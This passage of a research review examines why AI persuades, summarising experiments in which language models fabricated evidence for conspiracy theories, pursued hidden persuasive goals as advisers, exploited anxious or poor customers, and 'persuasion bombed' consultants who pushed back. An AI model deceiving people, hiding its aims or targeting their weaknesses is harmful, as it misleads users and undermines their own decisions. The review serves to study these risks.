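The models were told to be truthful but still made false claims, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, whose commentary Nature Asia quotes, attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". If they are right, a model can mislead voters more on behalf of one side even when nobody has asked it to. The referee also noted that accuracy did not correlate with persuasive success, which again suggests that false claims did not make the conversations persuasive.

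Participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them and still changed their minds, as people did in the open chats about basic income.

### Is flooding people with claims manipulation?

Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, writes that the chatbots work by overwhelming people with facts, some of them fabricated. If people give in because they can't keep up, exploiting that would be manipulation. But overload is only one possible reason more claims persuade, and the studies don't show that it is the actual one.

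The number of claims in a message is a feature of its text, but making those same 25 claims can also be manipulation, which concerns aims and methods. Whether it is manipulation depends on where we look for the aim.

In their published instructions, the researchers told every model to conceal its goal. If manipulation requires only a hidden objective, all eight strategies were manipulative, including the factual one. But concealment was the same for all eight, so it can't explain why the information strategy persuaded best. The rest of that strategy's instruction called for evidence, specific studies and a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals", which is close to a description of rational persuasion. Only the instruction to fabricate evidence was clearly meant to deceive, and it did not increase persuasion.

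The case for finding manipulation in the training is stronger. The reward model scored replies only by how far they were likely to move a person. If a false reply scored higher than a true one, the participant got the false reply. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the system had an incentive to influence people and no incentive to do it honestly. Similarly, a company that paid its sales staff by commission and never checked what they told customers would be partly to blame for their lies. Even so, the filtered replies were only slightly less accurate than the unfiltered ones, so the opportunity to deceive seems to have had little effect on how many false claims people read.

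The model would be manipulating people deliberately only if it made false claims because they persuade. Its false claims may instead come from the information instruction, which asked for facts the person was unlikely to know. Such facts are often obscure, so a language model is more likely to get them wrong, and if it has to supply dozens of them, it may fill the gaps with plausible inventions. One could test this by asking the same model for an equally long list of little-known facts on the same subject for a neutral briefing. If it made as many mistakes there, the aim of persuading would not be their cause.

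The best argument that the effect comes from the text itself is that the tactics people usually consider manipulative worked poorly. Invented personal stories, appeals to what others think and knowledge of the recipient's background added little or nothing, while facts added a good deal. Inaccurate claims showed no sign of persuading better than accurate ones. AI also lost its lead over champion debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage is mainly its capacity to produce text.

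The best argument for calling this manipulation is that the participant hears more than 20 claims in nine minutes from a speaker that hides its purpose. All the claims support one side, perhaps a third are wrong, and the participant has no realistic way to check them. El-Sayed and colleagues count misrepresenting information as manipulation when it is likely to damage someone's own decision-making, and making a case look far stronger than it is may well do that. Argyle argues in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democracy ideally lets the better argument win. This works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions, and a set of partly false claims for one position is neither reliable nor balanced.

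This second argument is convincing as a judgement of the practice, especially when the person responsible knows the error rate. A campaign that has read these results and still tells a chatbot to produce as many facts as possible can't call the false ones accidents. The argument is weaker as an explanation of why AI persuades. It would need evidence that people changed their views because the claims misled or exhausted them, and the available comparisons give no sign that the false claims made the messages more persuasive. A more direct test would replace the false claims with true ones before anyone read them, keeping the number of claims the same. The *Science* study did not try this. Its attempt to add lies failed largely because the model was already about as inaccurate without being asked to lie.

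## Arguing for conspiracy theories with and without permission to lie

Conspiracy theories are a good subject for testing how much lying helps a persuader, because there is little honest evidence for a false one. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

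The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained not to refuse harmful requests. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the model cited "classified documents" and laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminium in the air.

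The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place, and the safeguards made almost no difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against one.

None of the experiments had a control group without persuasion, but random drift can't explain why two randomly assigned groups moved in opposite directions. The experiments also had no human persuaders, so the results show how far AI persuasion depends on deception but not why AI persuades better than people do.

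Participants in the first two experiments liked the model better when it promoted the theory. In the first, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the debunking model. They also found it more collaborative, said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterward. They saw no difference in bias. One likely reason for the preference is that everyone had picked a theory they found partly believable, so the debunking model was disagreeing with them.

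A correction then reversed the effect. Participants read that the AI might have used false information, and a new instance of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims from the conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had just heard a debunking got the same kind of correction, and the debunking effect persisted, so a second chat doesn't simply undo the first. However, the corrections came immediately, before anyone had held the new belief for long.

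### Accurate claims only

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told ordinary GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking worked as well as before.

This compares two experiments, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But if the difference in samples explained the result, the debunking effect would probably have changed too.

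The instruction reduced the model's persuasive effect in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not argue for it. It often began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the weaker effect largely to them. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the effect it had with permission to lie, or roughly 7.6 points. By that estimate, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory account for about 3.

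So permission to lie made the case for a conspiracy theory stronger, but it is less clear that the lies themselves did. Most of the model's claims were accurate even when it was allowed to make things up. In the first experiment, fact-checking software judged as false 26.5% of the checkable claims the retrained model made for the theories and 11.8% of those it made against them. The most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the average for all such conversations.

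Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. A model can pick out suspicious details, leave out the ordinary explanation, and let the person draw the wrong conclusion. This would count as manipulation under most of the definitions that don't require falsehoods.

A conversation that is accurate on average can still contain an important lie, though. The model typically made 10 to 20 checkable claims for its side. If 14 claims score 90 out of 100 for accuracy and a fifteenth, about an invented document, scores 0, the average is still 84, even though the invented document may be what changed the person's mind.

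In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter of promoting conversations raised belief by only 5.1 points, less than half as much as the most accurate quarter in the second. Both groups contained few false claims, so the two figures should be closer if the instruction had only removed false claims. It probably also made the model more cautious about its conclusions. For example, the model might have mentioned an odd fact about the Kennedy assassination without insisting that it proved a plot.

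### Four newer models

The fourth experiment gave newer models the original instructions, including permission to invent evidence. These are the results when they had to promote the theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
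| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the theory instead, which is why belief fell.

Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and had the largest effect, while Gemini made the largest share and had the smallest effect. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also complied less often. But if the case was convincing because of the lies, Gemini and Grok should have had clearly larger effects than Claude.

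These models wrote about 2,600 words per conversation, twice as many as ordinary GPT-4o, and their effects were mostly larger both when they argued for the theory and when they argued against it. Claude, Grok and Gemini lowered belief by 17.1, 18.5 and 25.3 points when they argued against it. The larger effects fit the finding from the debates that writing more helps AI persuade, although newer models may also argue better.

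### What makes debunking work

The promotion experiments adapted a method from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). In that study, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds. A control group chatted about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% among those who discussed their theory. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction*.

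In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers of errors in the published dataset and inconsistencies in how the researchers had screened participants (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). Costello and colleagues corrected the data in September, and the corrected data cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and show about the same effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

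The 2024 study couldn't show which part of the conversation changed people's minds. The later component-removal study, in which GPT-4 lost most of its effect when it had to argue without evidence, also removed other parts one at a time. When GPT-4 had instructions to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard conversation. Belief fell by 11.9 points when participants expected a debate with the AI, and by 9.1 when they knew that the AI would try to change their minds. None of these drops differed significantly from the standard one, though the study could detect only large differences.

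The most useful result here comes from telling GPT-4 to inform, which removed the aim of persuading but kept the facts and counterarguments. Belief fell just as far as when GPT-4 was told to persuade, so the AI's effect didn't depend on that aim. The effect didn't depend on warmth either, because GPT-4 did much less to build rapport when it was told to inform.

Appeals to emotion did little to make up for the missing facts. In 91% of the conversations without facts, GPT-4's first message asked participants to think of people affected by the events, such as 9/11 victims and first responders. Costello and colleagues also compared individual conversations and found that beliefs changed more when the AI relied more on factual rebuttal or cited more sources, but not when it used more stories, rapport or appeals to empathy. These are only correlations, but they are consistent with the randomised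 result.

People who had changed their minds mostly credited facts and logic that addressed their own claims. This is weaker evidence, since few people would want to say that a chatbot had flattered them into it. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested arguments fitted to a person's values on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. These worked no better than arguments fitted to the person's information, though the AI checked the participants' claims in both cases.

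Trust in the speaker seems to play some part. In the debunking experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with low trust moved about 10.7 points more than a control group. In the promotion experiments, people who trusted AI more also moved further in whichever direction it argued. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that debunking also works when people think the AI is a human.

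### When there are few facts to give

If facts persuade people, AI should be less persuasive just after an event, when little is known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A debunking chat lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something else. It also beat a fact sheet of what was known by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk one. The fact sheet therefore lowered belief by only about 1 point more than the unrelated chat.

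Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the AI relied less on facts and logic than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution about what was still unknown, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

This complicates the idea that AI persuades by supplying many facts. A list of facts may do very little if it doesn't address someone's reasons for believing a theory, and a relevant argument can work with few facts. The chats about the two shootings had a smaller effect than GPT-5.2 had in the component-removal study, which was 13 points against a control group. People in that study could name any theory. More available evidence could explain the larger effect, but so could differences in participants and models.

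### Where the truth had an advantage

The average shifts in the first two promotion experiments suggest that AI persuades equally well for true and false conclusions, but the sizes of individual shifts suggest some advantage for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, about twice the share when it argued for it. Promotion more often led people to think that a theory might have something to it, while debunking changed fewer people's minds but changed them much more. The fourth experiment had the same pattern.

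One explanation is that good counterevidence can settle a question, while suspicious details can only raise doubts. Someone who thought the flag on the moon was waving in the wind may drop the idea on learning that a rod held it up. The scale may also account for part of the difference. People had to start at 60 or below to rise by 40 points, and at 40 or above to fall by that much. The debunking group started at 55 on average, so more of its members probably had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

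In the 2024 study, the chatbot failed to talk people out of conspiracies that really happened, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on unwitting people. The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) reports that it sometimes strengthened those beliefs. That chatbot made hardly any false claims. A chatbot allowed to invent evidence might have done better, as GPT-4o did when it promoted false theories.

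People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, it rose by about 9 points, just short of statistical significance. People may have worried about their reputation or been less convinced than their ratings suggest.

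### Whose aim was it?

When a model invented a document to support a theory, the deception was deliberate, but the researchers had chosen the aim. They had told it to make the strongest possible case and allowed it to make up evidence. Models often follow such instructions. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, for instance, GPT-4o-mini, when prompted, tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench.

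The retrained GPT-4o was equally free to lie whether it argued for or against the theories, but it made false claims less than half as often when it argued against them. This suggests that it invented evidence mainly where real evidence was lacking, as anyone told to win an argument might. That explanation doesn't assume that the model wanted people to believe in conspiracies.

Training still matters, because the four newer models had identical instructions but behaved very differently. Grok and Gemini lied in most of their claims, Claude in fewer than half, and GPT-5.2 in hardly any. Developers can therefore strongly influence how readily a model will carry out someone else's plan to deceive.

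GPT-5.2 comes closest to having a persuasive aim of its own. In most of its conversations, it tried to change people's minds in the opposite direction to the one instructed, presumably because of how OpenAI had trained it. But it made almost no false claims in doing so.

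## Manipulative tactics and hidden goals

Emotional pressure might explain why AI persuades so well, even if false claims don't. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal for their own country, such as ending tax breaks for British private schools or replacing Indian farm subsidies with cash. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a gentler one that took over an hour to work.

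About a third of the participants turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had the hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In half of these conversations, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same goal but no assigned tactics, and was instructed not to invent information or deceive anyone. As in the experiments on conspiracy theories, there were no human persuaders.

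### Counting manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on other people or institutions, making someone doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A second language model checked every reply Gemini had written in the policy conversations and marked any cues it found.

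Even when instructed to use manipulative cues, Gemini included at least one in only 30.3% of its replies. When given just a goal, it did so in 8.8%. Fear, guilt and maligning others were the most common cues.

The judge recognised obvious cues well, matching professors' labels on 95% of clear examples. On a harder set of replies, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with laypeople only 57% of the time. Experts also labelled a few of these harder cases. They agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance would produce, and with the laypeople no more often than chance.

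The definitions make such disagreement likely. An appeal to fear, for example, counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. Pointing out that facial recognition has put innocent people in jail is a legitimate argument, but suggesting that it could happen to anyone at any moment may be an exaggeration. Reasonable people will disagree about where exaggeration begins. The two percentages are therefore rough, but the same judge scored both kinds of conversation, so the large gap between them is probably real.

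### Many more cues, little more persuasion

Akbulut and colleagues measured belief change in two ways. They checked whether participants who started out opposed to Gemini's side switched to it, and whether those who were neutral or already leaned towards it moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal | Gemini with a goal and tactics |
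|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Strengthened their view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Strengthened their view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| | Strengthened their view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

The researchers counted cues only in conversations about public policy. In those conversations, instructing Gemini to manipulate people more than tripled the share of replies with a cue but made no significant difference to people's beliefs or actions. About 40% signed a petition after talking to the manipulative version, and 39% after talking to the other version.

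The tactics may still have helped a little. The researchers made 12 comparisons between the two versions of Gemini, using two measures of belief and two of action in each of three subjects. Only three differences were significant, one in finance and two in health, but all three favoured the manipulative version. It also did at least as well in the other nine comparisons, though one was practically a tie. The comparisons aren't independent, because the same people provided several of the measures, but the pattern looks more like a small benefit than none.

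Something other than the cues could explain that benefit. Gemini with only a goal had to be honest, and if the manipulative version had more freedom to mislead, that could account for some of its lead. In health, the manipulative version may also have done better simply because the instruction to use tactics gave it more to say. Participants rated the goal-only version 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version, and found it more repetitive. The goal-only version even strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The researchers suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions, which made the conversation dull.

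The researchers conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not reliably predict how successful it will be. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a model is just by counting its appeals to fear and guilt. However, these experiments compared one model under two sets of instructions, so they don't show whether models that manipulate more than others also tend to be more persuasive.

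### Which cues went with belief change

If some cues persuade people and others annoy them, an instruction to use all of them might make little difference on average. The researchers therefore also checked whether beliefs changed more in conversations that contained a particular cue.

People were less likely to change their beliefs when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. None of these cues was significantly associated with petitions or donations.

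These are correlations, and participants' resistance could explain the negative ones. Gemini may have appealed to fear or guilt when its other arguments had failed. Resistant participants would then see more of these appeals and also change their minds less, even if the appeals worked well on everyone else. The positive correlations could arise in a similar way, since someone who complains about corrupt officials prompts Gemini to agree and may already be inclined to accept its argument.

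The topic matters too. Someone arguing against police surveillance has more reason to cast doubt on institutions than someone arguing for a railway, and people may also change their minds more easily about one topic than the other. A better test would randomly assign Gemini to make the same case with or without an appeal to guilt.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) also found that manipulative tactics predicted belief change poorly. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, they gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and prompted it to use manipulative tactics. They then scored the conversations using four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

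Unpredictable belief change doesn't explain this, because when language models predicted the change directly, their predictions correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5. The tactics that the detection methods look for may not be what changes people's beliefs. But Shen and colleagues counted a change away from GPT-4o's position the same as a change towards it, so a tactic that made people more likely to agree could go unnoticed if it did not affect the average size of the change.

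### Advisers with a hidden objective

If tactics add little, a hidden goal may be enough to lead people to a bad choice. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) tested this with 233 participants, who each got advice from one of three versions of GPT-4o. Some made financial choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend.

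Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful. For choosing a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a probable scam, an expensive model with needless features, and a cheap one with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. For an emotional problem, they were avoiding it, venting without trying to solve it, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options from 1 to 10, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

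The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. The manipulative adviser had a secret objective to promote one of the harmful options. It scored 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one. A third adviser had the same objective and a list of established psychological tactics to choose from.

These are the odds ratios for rating the secretly promoted option above the good one, compared with the neutral adviser:

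| Adviser | Financial choices | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 |

If 10% of people preferred the harmful option after talking to the neutral adviser, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 37%, and one of 7.96 to about 47%.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants did not detect the advisers' hidden motives and still rated the advisers as helpful. Their feedback suggested that few people expect an AI adviser to have hidden motives, particularly when the problem is emotional. Similarly, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, most shoppers did not notice that the chatbot was steering them towards sponsored books.

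The results suggest that the model's goal matters a great deal and that adding a psychologist's list of tactics makes little difference. This makes sense if a model with a goal can already sell without the list, for example by praising a tracker's low price and not mentioning the subscription.

But even the manipulative adviser without the list was instructed to work out what the user believed, wanted and felt, and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality, before choosing a strategy. The experiment therefore compares tactics the model chose for itself with tactics from a list. It can't show how well the adviser would have done if it had only described the product.

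The list of tactics may also have helped with financial choices. With about 39 people for each adviser and type of problem, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the odds ratios of 5.24 and 7.96, and Sabour and colleagues say that tactics may add something there. The choices were hypothetical, so people had little reason to resist bad advice. The neutral adviser was trying to help, so the odds ratios compare bad advice with good advice. That difference is probably larger than the difference between bad advice and no advice.

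### The same goal in human hands

Sabour and colleagues did not test whether human advisers with the same hidden objective would have done as well. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran such a comparison with two imaginary index funds, one of which was always worse for the investor.

Both funds tracked the same index, but one charged a higher fee on each purchase and the other took a larger share of the savings at the end. If an investor pays in *x* each period, the purchase fee is *β* and the final fee is a share *α*, the payout is proportional to (*x* − *β*)(1 − *α*). Market returns multiply this by the same number for both funds, so the same fund is better whatever the market does.

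If someone pays in 100 each period, a fund that takes 1 per purchase and 10% at the end leaves 99 × 0.9, or 89.1, of each payment before any market gains or losses. A fund that takes 5 per purchase and 5% at the end leaves 95 × 0.95, or about 90.3, so it is better. For someone who pays in only 50, the first fund is better. Few people would work this out in their heads, which gives an adviser a good deal of influence.

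The AI adviser was a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and had instructions to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund rose 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The human advisers were ordinary participants who earned a commission if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. They also influenced people's choices, but less than the AI did. A chatbot presented as belonging to the investor's bank moved 9.9 points more people to the better fund than the human advisers did, and 13.6 points more to the worse one. Participants who said they worked as financial advisers had an influence closer to the AI's, but still smaller.

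In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg argues that the objectives built into an AI system and the economic interests behind it ultimately matter most. They do matter for where the advice leads people, but the human advisers had the same objective, and even a financial interest in it, and persuaded fewer people. As in the quiz, the AI also persuaded more people than the humans did when arguing for the right choice.

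It is less clear why the AI did better. The AI and the human advisers exchanged similar numbers of messages, used similar arguments, mostly about fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. The AI's replies were longer and more analytical, but these and similar measured features accounted for little of the gap. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings accounted for much more of it. This is weak evidence, because the same model also wrote the AI's side of the conversations and may rate its own style more highly. Even if the ratings are fair, they don't show what made the AI's arguments more persuasive.

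### Tactics that nobody requested

Models given a goal sometimes choose manipulative tactics on their own. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which of two options a model recommended when it had no goal, then instructed it to get the customer to take the other one. The researchers wrote the customers' messages, some of which mentioned feeling very anxious or having hardly any money.

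In one example, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund every time. When its goal was to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% without a goal to 54.1% with one. The fifteenth model, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed that option in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can apparently train a model not to follow such goals.

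To see whether the models targeted weakness, the researchers compared anxious customers with calm ones, and poor customers with those who said money was no problem. With the goal, the models used the customer's situation as a sales argument more often in every group, but the increase was 6.7 percentage points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones and 10.4 points larger for poor customers than for better-off ones. However, customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject got slightly less of this treatment than those who said they knew a lot.

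The instruction named only the option to sell, so the models came up with this tactic themselves. They used it more often when they had a goal, and their use of it depended on who the customer was, which is some evidence that it served the goal. But customer service agents often mention a customer's worries to show sympathy, and a model that has learned this habit and must also recommend the voucher could combine the two without planning to exploit the person. No real customers took part, so the study can't show whether the tactic works.

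### Persuasive techniques in everyday answers

Manipulative cues seem to be much rarer when the model has no goal. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to participants simulated by another model. Cues appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's replies when it had a goal, but in 1.9% when its task was to help the participant decide.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* appears to find the opposite. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer everyday questions adapted from Reddit posts. They also had a model play users who argued, asked for facts or vented. Of 7,657 replies written without instructions to persuade, all but three contained at least one persuasive technique.

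The two studies counted different things. The list of 40 techniques in *Spontaneous Persuasion* includes giving logical reasons (found in 68.9% of the replies) and encouragement. By this standard, a doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics is using a persuasive technique. We can use such a broad list to describe how models write, but not to determine whether they are trying to change anyone's mind.

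People used fewer of these techniques. Of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one, and only 22.6% gave logical reasons. Commenters appealed more often than the models to negative emotions or to the experience of ordinary people, and occasionally used threats, which the models never did. The study doesn't seem to have adjusted for length, and a long reply has more room for techniques than a short comment. Still, the results give no sign that models are more manipulative than people in ordinary conversation.

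The pattern looks more like a learned style than an intention to persuade. The models used much the same mix of techniques whether the user argued, asked a factual question or told a story, while someone determined to win would probably adapt to resistance. The mix differed more between models, with Claude relying more on evidence and Qwen3 on emotional support, which suggests that training shaped it. When instructed to persuade, the models gave more logical reasons and selectively framed information far more often, but they almost stopped inviting the user to reflect on the question. A model already trying to persuade without those instructions would have had little reason to offer that invitation.

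Learned habits can still influence people. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. Encouragement is often kind and appropriate, but it could also strengthen a harmful belief. The conversations had no human users, so the study couldn't measure such effects.

### When professionals push back

*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study in which real people resisted. Seventy-two Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and tried to check its answers. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because it includes people who did not challenge the model.

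GPT-4 often defended its original conclusion, even when it was wrong, and tried harder to persuade the consultants as they pushed back. It first gave more statistics to support its answer. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but did not change its conclusion. After further questions, it combined claims about its own credibility with more logical arguments and tried to build rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

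This is better evidence of a persuasive strategy than a count of techniques in friendly conversations, because GPT-4's replies changed in response to resistance. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, attributes the behaviour to a design intended for "adoption and stickiness", which would make the goal the developer's. But the study recorded what GPT-4 did and didn't test why, and each stage has a more ordinary explanation.

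Asking a model to justify an answer is a request for more evidence, so the extra statistics may be a response to that request. Models trained on human ratings often apologize and flatter, because people tend to like polite answers. GPT-4 also bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its first conclusion, so it may keep defending that conclusion for consistency. Consultants who pushed hardest may also have had the longest conversations, which would give GPT-4 more replies in which to use a wider range of arguments, even if it wasn't reacting to the pressure.

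A learned style therefore explains the study's results at least as well as an intention to win. One test would be to give GPT-4 somebody else's conclusion and ask it to check it under the same questioning. If it defended that conclusion just as stubbornly, the likelier cause would be a general habit of justifying whatever is already in the conversation. Another test would be to tell GPT-4 that the decision had already been made and that the consultant only wanted to understand the analysis. It should then stop trying to persuade if its aim was to secure agreement, but would probably carry on if it was following a habit.

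## The same words attributed to an AI or to a person

To find out whether AI persuades better because it seems to have no motive, researchers have to change what people believe about the speaker while keeping the message the same. They can give everyone the same text and vary only the source label. For conversations, they can have an AI write all the replies and tell some participants that their partner is human. The replies will differ between conversations, but the same model writes them all under the same instructions.

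Truthful labels don't isolate the speaker's effect in this way. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, people tend to like AI messages when they don't know the source and to prefer human ones when they do. For example, Karinshak and colleagues found that people rated AI's pro-vaccination messages above real ones from the CDC, the US public health agency, but preferred the CDC's when they knew the sources. Those people were reacting to two different texts and to the CDC's reputation, so the comparison can't show what the word "AI" does by itself.

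### Openness to an opposing view

Some of the clearest evidence that an AI label can help comes from Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*. They ran four preregistered studies in which 2,116 participants read messages that argued against their own views. In the first two, the message was about universal healthcare. Some readers thought that ChatGPT had written it. The others thought the author was another participant (in the first study) or an expert on the topic (in the second). These are their average ratings of the source:

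| Rating | ChatGPT (first study) | Another participant | ChatGPT (second study) | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent on persuading | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Judging from the p-values and sample sizes, the smallest (persuasive intent in the first study) was about 0.2 standard deviations, and the others were about 0.3 or more.

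Readers thought ChatGPT had some intent to persuade them, rating it above 5 in both studies, but they saw more intent in a person. The gap was wider when the person was an expert rather than a fellow participant, because the human's rating was almost a full point higher while ChatGPT's hardly changed. Readers may have assumed that an expert who bothers to argue has a position to defend.

The third study attributed a message about vaccination to either Bard, then Google's chatbot, or a social media influencer. Readers who thought the message came from Bard were more receptive to the opposing view, and more willing to share the message and look for more information. The fourth study attributed a message about gun control to either PaLM 2, a Google model, or an advocacy group. Readers were again more receptive under the AI label. They also felt warmer towards people on the other side, rating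 them 40.5 on a feeling thermometer, compared with 36.0 under the advocacy group label, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

In the vaccination study, Lu and colleagues conclude from a mediation analysis that people were more receptive because they saw the AI as less biased, better informed and less intent on persuading them. The analysis included all three perceptions in one model. Tormala told Walsh that when someone on the other side argues with us, we assume they are uninformed and biased and just want to win. But part of the AI label's benefit may come from a reputation for knowledge rather than a lack of visible motives, since a well-informed source is worth hearing even if it wants something. Readers also gave these ratings after reading the message, so the message itself may have shaped them.

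People can be receptive to a message without changing their attitudes. Someone can listen willingly to the case against vaccination, pass it on to a friend and still believe in vaccines. Lu and colleagues have evidence that the AI label also helps to change attitudes, but they describe it as preliminary. In the third and fourth studies, the human sources were an influencer and an advocacy group, which many people expect to have an agenda. A human with no obvious stake might have done as well as the AI.

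### Arguing less with something that can't be persuaded

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants could answer back, unlike readers of a single message. They discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply and tried to persuade each participant of the opposite view. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to another participant.

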